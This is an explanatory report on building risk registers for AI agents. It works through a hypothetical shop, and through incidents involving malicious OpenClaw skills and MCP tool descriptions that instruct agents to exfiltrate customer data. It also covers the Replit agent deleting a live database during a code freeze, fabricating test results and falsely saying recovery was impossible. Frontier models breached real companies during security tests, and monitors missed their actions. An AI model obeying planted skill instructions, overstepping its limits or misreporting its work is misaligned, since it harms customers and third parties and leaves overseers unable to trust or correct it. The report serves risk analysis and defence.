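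A skill is a small package built around a text file, SKILL.md, that states in ordinary language what the skill is for, when to use it and what to do. Only about 10 per cent of the skills that Koc and colleagues studied included code files. When the description seems useful for the task, the agent loads the whole text, and the model follows it with whatever permissions the user has given the agent.

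Suppose the shop's warehouse manager uses OpenClaw and installs a skill that estimates postage. The skill's description instructs the agent to use it for any task involving an order. The text that follows instructs the agent to send the customer's name, address and order history to the publisher's website, "for an accurate estimate". The agent follows these instructions, so customers' data leave the shop even though nobody has altered the agent's program, the model or the shop's software.

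A rule against following instructions in GitHub issues would at least make sense as a defence against the planted issue, because the stranger's text there was meant to be information. A similar rule would not work for skills, because they are meant to contain instructions and an agent that ignored those instructions could not use any skills.

A skill's description also affects how often it causes harm. A malicious skill that the shop's agent uses for every order will expose far more customers than one it uses only for parcels to Norway. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that ClawHavoc's malicious skills had overly broad descriptions, which made agents use them for many kinds of task. Attackers also copied popular skills under almost identical names.

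Tools that connect through MCP carry a similar risk. An MCP server gives the model a description of each tool, and the model may treat part of that description as an instruction. The publisher can also change the description after a company has approved the tool. Microsoft's revised list of failure modes covers both skills and MCP tools, but a company has to find out which ones its agents load.

### Why scanning helps only partly

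After ClawHavoc, the maintainers arranged for VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, to scan every skill. OpenClaw says it approves skills with a clean result, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and repeats the scans daily. It also admits that a harmful instruction in natural language "won't trigger a virus signature".

*ASTELD* calls conventional code scanners, including VirusTotal, fundamentally insufficient for this reason. The criticism is fair for VirusTotal's virus signatures but too strong for the whole service, which also uses a language model to check the skill's text for instructions that could lead an agent into unsafe behaviour, though the model may not recognise them reliably.

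The results in Koc and colleagues' study are not encouraging. Three scanners flagged 35,600 skills between them, but in 82 per cent of cases only one of the three raised the flag. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills, and 5,075 others. Fewer than 3 per cent of its warnings therefore concerned a skill that ClawHub judged malicious:

150 / 5,225 ≈ 0.029.

NVIDIA's scanner, which looks for risky instructions and permissions, flagged three quarters of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the malicious ones. A company that used it alone would miss most of the malware. ClawHub's verdicts are also an imperfect standard, because they come from a language model that receives the scanners' results.

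Most of the 206 probably contained malicious code, since VirusTotal flagged so many of them. This might mean that attacks written only in prose are rare or that the review seldom detects them, but the data are not enough to tell which.

Part of the difficulty is that the same sentence can be harmless in one skill and used to steal data in another. Warnings about data leaving the user's computer were slightly more common among skills that ClawHub judged clean (1,196) than among suspicious ones (996). A skill that summarises email, for example, has to send the summary somewhere. The shop can judge better than any scanner that a postage estimate needs a weight and a postcode but not an order history.

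### What maintainers and users could each fix

Skills can also fail without an attacker. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a large reorganisation of OpenClaw's code that broke many existing skills at once because the project had no stable, versioned rules for how skills connect to it. A shop that depended on one of these skills to send parcels could have had its deliveries delayed.

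| Problem | Maintainers could | Users could |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed control pages | Keep the default private and warn users who change it | Keep the page off the public internet |
| Flaws in OpenClaw's code | Publish a corrected version | Install it promptly |
| Malicious code in skills | Vet publishers, scan skills and block bad ones | Install few skills, from publishers they trust |
| Harmful instructions in skills | Review the text and require clear disclosure | Read the text and limit what the agent can reach |
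| Skills that stop working | Keep connections stable between versions | Test an update on a copy first |

Most rows in the register need action from both the maintainers and the users. NixOS, a Linux project that tracks flaws in the software it distributes, records a flaw that let OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.22 load untrusted plugins. Only the maintainers could fix the code, and users had to update to get the fix. SiliconANGLE reported in February that many exposed copies were out of date, although fixes for several serious flaws were available.

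Users can guard against harmful instructions more dependably than maintainers can, by limiting what the agent can open. If the agent can't open the order histories, the postage skill can't disclose them, whoever wrote it. Digital signatures, which ClawHub had proposed but not introduced by the time of Koc and colleagues' study, would show who published a skill and whether anyone had altered it, but not whether its instructions were harmful.

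### Two ecosystem rows

The shop could enter the postage skill and the pan order as follows.

| Field | Postage skill | Pan order |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An update tells the warehouse agent to send customers' data to the skill's publisher | The agents agree on 100 cases when the shop wants 100 pans |
| Consequence | Names, addresses and order histories reach a stranger | A bill for £12,000 instead of £1,000 |
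| Ecosystem cause | ClawHub accepts skills from people the shop can't identify, and its scans may miss harmful instructions | The marketplace doesn't define "unit" |
| Who can remove the cause | ClawHub's maintainers, but only in part | The marketplace operator |
| Contract terms | None available | Right to cancel within 24 hours |
| Narrower scope | The agent sees only weights and postcodes, and uses a fixed version of the skill that the developer has read | At most 20 units per order, and no further order until the first delivery arrives |
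| Monitoring | Software blocks and reports data sent to a new address | A clerk checks each confirmation the same day |
| Withdraw if | The skill asks for more data without a good reason | The operator refuses a right to cancel |
| Collective action | Report the skill; support signing on ClawHub | Ask for a definition together with other buyers |
| Risk owner | Head of operations | Purchasing manager |

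A risk owner needs authority, but nobody at the shop has any over ClawHub or the marketplace. The two managers can still control the shop's exposure. The head of operations can decide which data the agent sees and can stop it altogether. The purchasing manager can limit orders or go back to buying by telephone. If the shop assigned the first row to a warehouse clerk without such authority, the clerk could be blamed for a risk they had no power to reduce.

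A contract helps only if the shop can hold someone to it. The marketplace operator has a name, an address and a reason to keep its customers, but the skill's publisher may be a week-old account whose promises are worth very little. For the skill, the shop has to rely mainly on limiting the agent's access.

Narrower scope works even if the shop has misunderstood the cause. With at most 20 units per order, the worst result of the same confusion is

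20 × 12 × £10 = £2,400.

The shop expected to pay £200 for that order, so the mistake costs it at most £2,200 instead of £11,000. The shop then discovers the problem when the first delivery arrives. Requiring the purchasing manager to approve the original order would probably have helped less, because a manager who also thought a unit meant one pan would have approved it. The limit slows restocking, so the shop may want to relax it for suppliers it knows well.

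Monitoring is more useful when the shop can still reverse the event. A clerk who notices 1,200 pans on the confirmation can cancel the order that afternoon. But if the log shows that 500 addresses have gone to a stranger, the clerk can only warn the customers, so the software in the first row has to block the transfer as well as report it.

Withdrawing a tool requires a working substitute. Warehouse staff can look up postage by hand for a few days if somebody still knows how and the price list is up to date. Setting the condition for withdrawal in advance also helps, because a team that has come to depend on a tool will usually find a reason to keep it longer.

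Collective action is the only one of these measures that could remove the cause in either row, but it is also the slowest. Reid and colleagues point out that no single company can supply common identities, reputation systems or a way to halt a failure across several platforms. They also note that companies rarely publish the failures they find internally, so each may have to learn about the same bad tool separately. The shop can share what it finds and join other buyers in asking for a definition of "unit", since a request from ten buyers is harder to ignore than a request from one. The shop should not lower its estimate of the residual risk until the marketplace has adopted the definition and the suppliers' agents are using it.

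## Two incidents tested against the register

Companies keep most of their agents' failures private, but a few have become public in enough detail to test a risk register against. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. A year later, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests.

### A deletion during a code freeze

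Replit's website lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days using Replit to build a web app for a database of business contacts. The app, the database and the agent all ran on Replit, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a reposted press article.

Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had also told it not to change any code without permission, and SFist (2025) quotes a further instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent still deleted the live database, which, according to Dhaka Stream, held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent also made up data and test results, and told Lemkin that recovery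 was impossible.

In fact, the data could be recovered. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes. Vanlightly writes in a blog post that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice, rolled back the database and got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible".

There is less evidence about what Replit changed afterwards. *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, an article on the small website Geeks Around Globe, mentions separate databases and a safer rollback. Separating the databases is the stronger measure if it means the agent works on a copy and can't reach the live records. A rollback only limits the damage, and the user has to know it is available.

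SFist also repeats the agent's statement that it had "panicked". An agent's account of its own reasoning is poor evidence of the cause. "Panic" would also be a useless entry in a register because it doesn't suggest a repair, whereas "no software enforced the freeze" describes something a developer can change.

The table sorts the causes from the point of view of Lemkin's company.

| Contributing cause | Source | Why someone might sort it differently |
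|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted data despite clear instructions | Technical | Only Replit and its model supplier could change the agent |
| No software enforced the freeze | Technical | Lemkin chose to rely on an instruction, which is organisational |
| Replit let the agent reach live data during development | Ecosystem | Lemkin could have kept the live records elsewhere |
| Lemkin didn't know that a rollback would restore the data | Organisational | The agent gave false information about recovery, which is technical |

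Replit would class the third cause as technical or organisational in its own register, because it designed the platform. AI Incident Database's *Replit*, an entry in a public collection of incident reports, lists Replit as both developer and deployer. That is reasonable for a public record, but if Lemkin's company copied that classification, it would overlook its own decision to let an agent work on live data.

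### Security tests that reached real companies

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can attack computers. In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, the model must break into a fictional organisation's systems and retrieve hidden data. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first results on 30 July. On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident that the first search had missed. In all four, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the test environment, built by the security company Irregular, was open to the internet because of a configuration error.

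| Model | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Entered the systems of a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and took data | It recognised that the company was real, assumed that the exercise included it, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's systems | It reasoned that everything was simulated, and continued |
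| An internal research model | Entered one outside company's systems | It eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay in the test setup rather than the models' conduct. In September, it judged the conduct misaligned because the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing (*biased reasoning*) and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task (*recklessness*). It also found that the models had never pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

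The revision rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concedes that in July it was too confident in judging Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements. Anthropic is assessing its own models here, and it has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate investigation.

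Meta and Google had similar cases with the same supplier, Irregular. In early August, Meta said that a misconfiguration in Irregular's tests had let one of Meta's models reach the internet and break into another company's service (ABC News, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini stopped as soon as it recognised the companies as real.

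Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google did not consider Gemini's behaviour to be misalignment. Like Gemini, Anthropic's research model stopped, but it kept attacking in most reruns from earlier points in the same incident. Gemini's three stops are therefore weak evidence that it would stop reliably.

### Where the sorting is disputable

The open connection looks like an ecosystem cause for the three developers, because one supplier's environment exposed them all. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff chose a company name they believed was fictional and missed a little-known real website with the same name.

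Anthropic attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. Either side could have checked the connection before a run, so the missing check is an organisational cause at both companies. Each company needs a row for it in its register, because a row in the supplier's register alone doesn't oblige the developer to check.

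The prompt is also hard to classify as a technical or organisational cause. Its text is a technical cause, since it misdescribed the environment and set no limits on where Claude could look. But people wrote it, and no procedure required them to check that it was accurate.

The models' conduct seems clearly to be a technical risk, but Irregular doubts that the main incident reveals anything notable about "the capabilities or behavior of any specific AI model". This doubt is more convincing for capabilities than for behaviour, since Irregular says most leading models could easily break into the poorly protected website. But the models differ in whether they would. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models may have recognised the simulation,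 so the difference in real conditions could be larger or smaller.

An organisational decision probably contributed to this conduct. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task. It released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable, and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. If a register listed only "biased reasoning", the problem would go to researchers, and managers would not learn from the register that they had given up some safety for usability.

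### What each method could have found

The rows below are plausible results of each method, written after the incidents.

| Method | Database deletion | Test intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | The agent deletes live data while changing the app | The test environment fails to block the internet |
| STPA | The agent changes data during a freeze; the user receives false feedback about recovery | Staff start a run before anyone confirms that the connection is closed; the model can't end an exercise that has gone wrong |
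| Threat modelling | The agent can cross from development to live data | A model built to attack can cross from the test environment to outside systems |

FMEA alone would have found the deletion, because data loss is an obvious failure for a database tool. STPA would also have caught the false report about recovery, which could have made a temporary loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it. STPA also has an advantage in the security tests, because the developer, the supplier and the model had different information about the internet connection. Threat modelling could have found the open boundary, but only if the team treated its own model as a possible attacker. Irregular notes that most security systems protect an organisation from outside threats, and that few tools stop its own agents from harming others.

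Published lists already contained much of this. Microsoft's failure modes of April 2025 include an agent that deletes a whole table after a user asks it to "get rid of" one record, but the cause in that example is an ambiguous request. A team that copied the entry might have made the agent ask users to clarify unclear instructions, but Lemkin's instructions were clear. Microsoft's entry on excessive agency leads to a better safeguard, removing the agent's power to delete live data. ARC's likelihood rating of 4 for database deletion cites Replit's tool, so it does not count as a prediction.

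For the tests, the closest list of risks was in Anthropic's own system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. These had described milder cases of biased reasoning and recklessness, and one reported that a model called Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. Anthropic was still training that model in February 2026, so the card came too late to warn of the first incident, in January. The later incidents are harder to excuse, though Anthropic says it had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its limits.

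### The danger of hindsight

Anyone who knows how an incident ended can almost always find a row that fits it, because Microsoft's list has 34 failure modes and ARC's has 46 entries, many of them broad. A match doesn't show that a team would have chosen that row before the incident, given it a high priority and paid for the right safeguard.

An FMEA team might well have listed the open connection and then done nothing about it. Anthropic writes that a test environment with only fictional targets can appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real. The team would probably have rated the connection's severity low and, since staff believed they had closed it, its occurrence low too. Those ratings would have put it near the bottom of the register.

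The warning signs were also harder to see at the time than they are in a summary. Irregular found the problem in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary alarms helped little because the models were supposed to be attacking something.

A fairer test would give a team the design and instructions as they stood before the incident, without saying what went wrong, as the aviation experts' trial of STPA did. The organisers would count false leads as well as hits, because a team that includes the right hazard in a list of 500 has helped much less than a team that puts it among its first ten. Until somebody runs such a test, the table of methods shows only that the incident could fit within each method.

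### Why incident counts make weak rates

The AI Incident Database records a date, the companies involved, a short description and links to press reports. Its entry on Replit lists five reports of one incident, so counting reports would give a figure five times too high. The entry is useful evidence that an agent can delete a live database during a freeze. But it doesn't record how many people used Replit's agent that week without losing anything, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

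Anthropic's figures have more than one possible denominator, and the result depends heavily on which one a reader chooses. The last row comes from a separate case, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

| Runs with harmful or unsanctioned actions | Out of | Rate |
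|---|---|---|
| 6, found by July | 141,006 security test runs that might have had internet access | 1 in 23,501 |
| 7, found by September | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |
| 9, at the UK institute | 43 runs with internet access | 1 in 5 |

A register should state the condition along with each number, for example "1 in 5 when this model has a hacking task and an open connection", because none of these figures is a general rate at which Claude attacks outsiders. The second is so low because most of the 481 million transcripts gave Claude no opportunity to do so. The third covers one model, without its usual safeguards, in a task that called for hacking. A company that uses Claude to sort invoices can't apply any of them to its own case.

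The number of incidents is also uncertain. Anthropic's four, Google's three and Meta's one add up to eight, but Irregular says the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue as the first and are not materially separate incidents. Several models attacked the same real website, so adding up each developer's victims could count one company more than once. Grouping losses by root cause, as Basel does, would reduce the total, while a company that wants to know how often its models misbehave would count runs.

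Public counts miss many incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Google felt that its cases did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and it confirmed them after a newspaper had reported them. Lemkin's case became known because he posted about it. A search that finds no incidents may also have missed some. METR (2026) found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders in an initial scan of its own tests, but Anthropic's first search had missed a case.

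Reporting schemes help only partly. ASD (2026), the Australian agency that includes the ACSC, asks organisations to report unauthorised access and other cyber incidents. It can't use volunteered information for regulatory purposes, which removes one reason to stay silent. However, "unauthorised access" describes what happened to a computer, so a report might not show that an agent was responsible. Californian law requires AI developers to report some incidents, but it would not require a report from a kitchenware shop whose rented agent pays customers twice.

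### How an incident should change the register

An incident can reveal a risk missing from the register, a wrong likelihood, or a safeguard that doesn't work. Lemkin's case adds at least one row to the register of a company with a coding agent, "the agent gives false information about recovery". The response is to practise restoring the data without the agent's help. The security tests add the row "a fictional target has the same name as a real one" to a test supplier's register. Irregular now plans to check names before each run, because somebody can register a new website at any time.

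A *revised likelihood* needs more care, because one failure elsewhere is little evidence of how often similar failures will happen here. After the test incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing increased uncertainty. This is a sensible way to change a rating when there is no reliable failure rate.

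An organisation's own records allow a more precise revision. The kitchenware shop expected its ledger check to reduce double refunds to 1 in 2,000, or one a month. Suppose four occur in the first month. If the estimate were right and the refunds independent, the chance of four or more would be

1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 0.02.

This is unlikely enough for the shop to raise its estimate, provisionally to 1 in 500. At £60 each, the four payments cost £240, more than the £100 a month it had decided to tolerate. The shop should also check what the four have in common. If a clerk had opened two return numbers for one parcel each time, the shop would have to repair the safeguard as well as correct the estimate.

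The most useful lesson may be about safeguards that failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on the test environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is closed, to make sure the task has a solution, and to monitor runs as they happen. Prompts should also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". If the connection turns out to be open, a statement that there is no internet would be false, but the instruction would still apply.

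Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One of them, a language model that reviews records after a run, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. But the same monitor probably caught the research model only because that model had described the harm in its reasoning. A company with such a monitor could therefore run it with and without the reasoning, and record both results beside the safeguard in the register.

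Lemkin's freeze was an instruction that the agent could ignore, so the shop should find every row that relies on the same kind of protection, including rows unrelated to the incident. The shop's refund row lists the maximum impact as "£200 at most", but that limit exists only in the agent's instructions, written by the head of customer service. Until the payment software enforces the limit, the shop could lose as much as the software lets the agent send.
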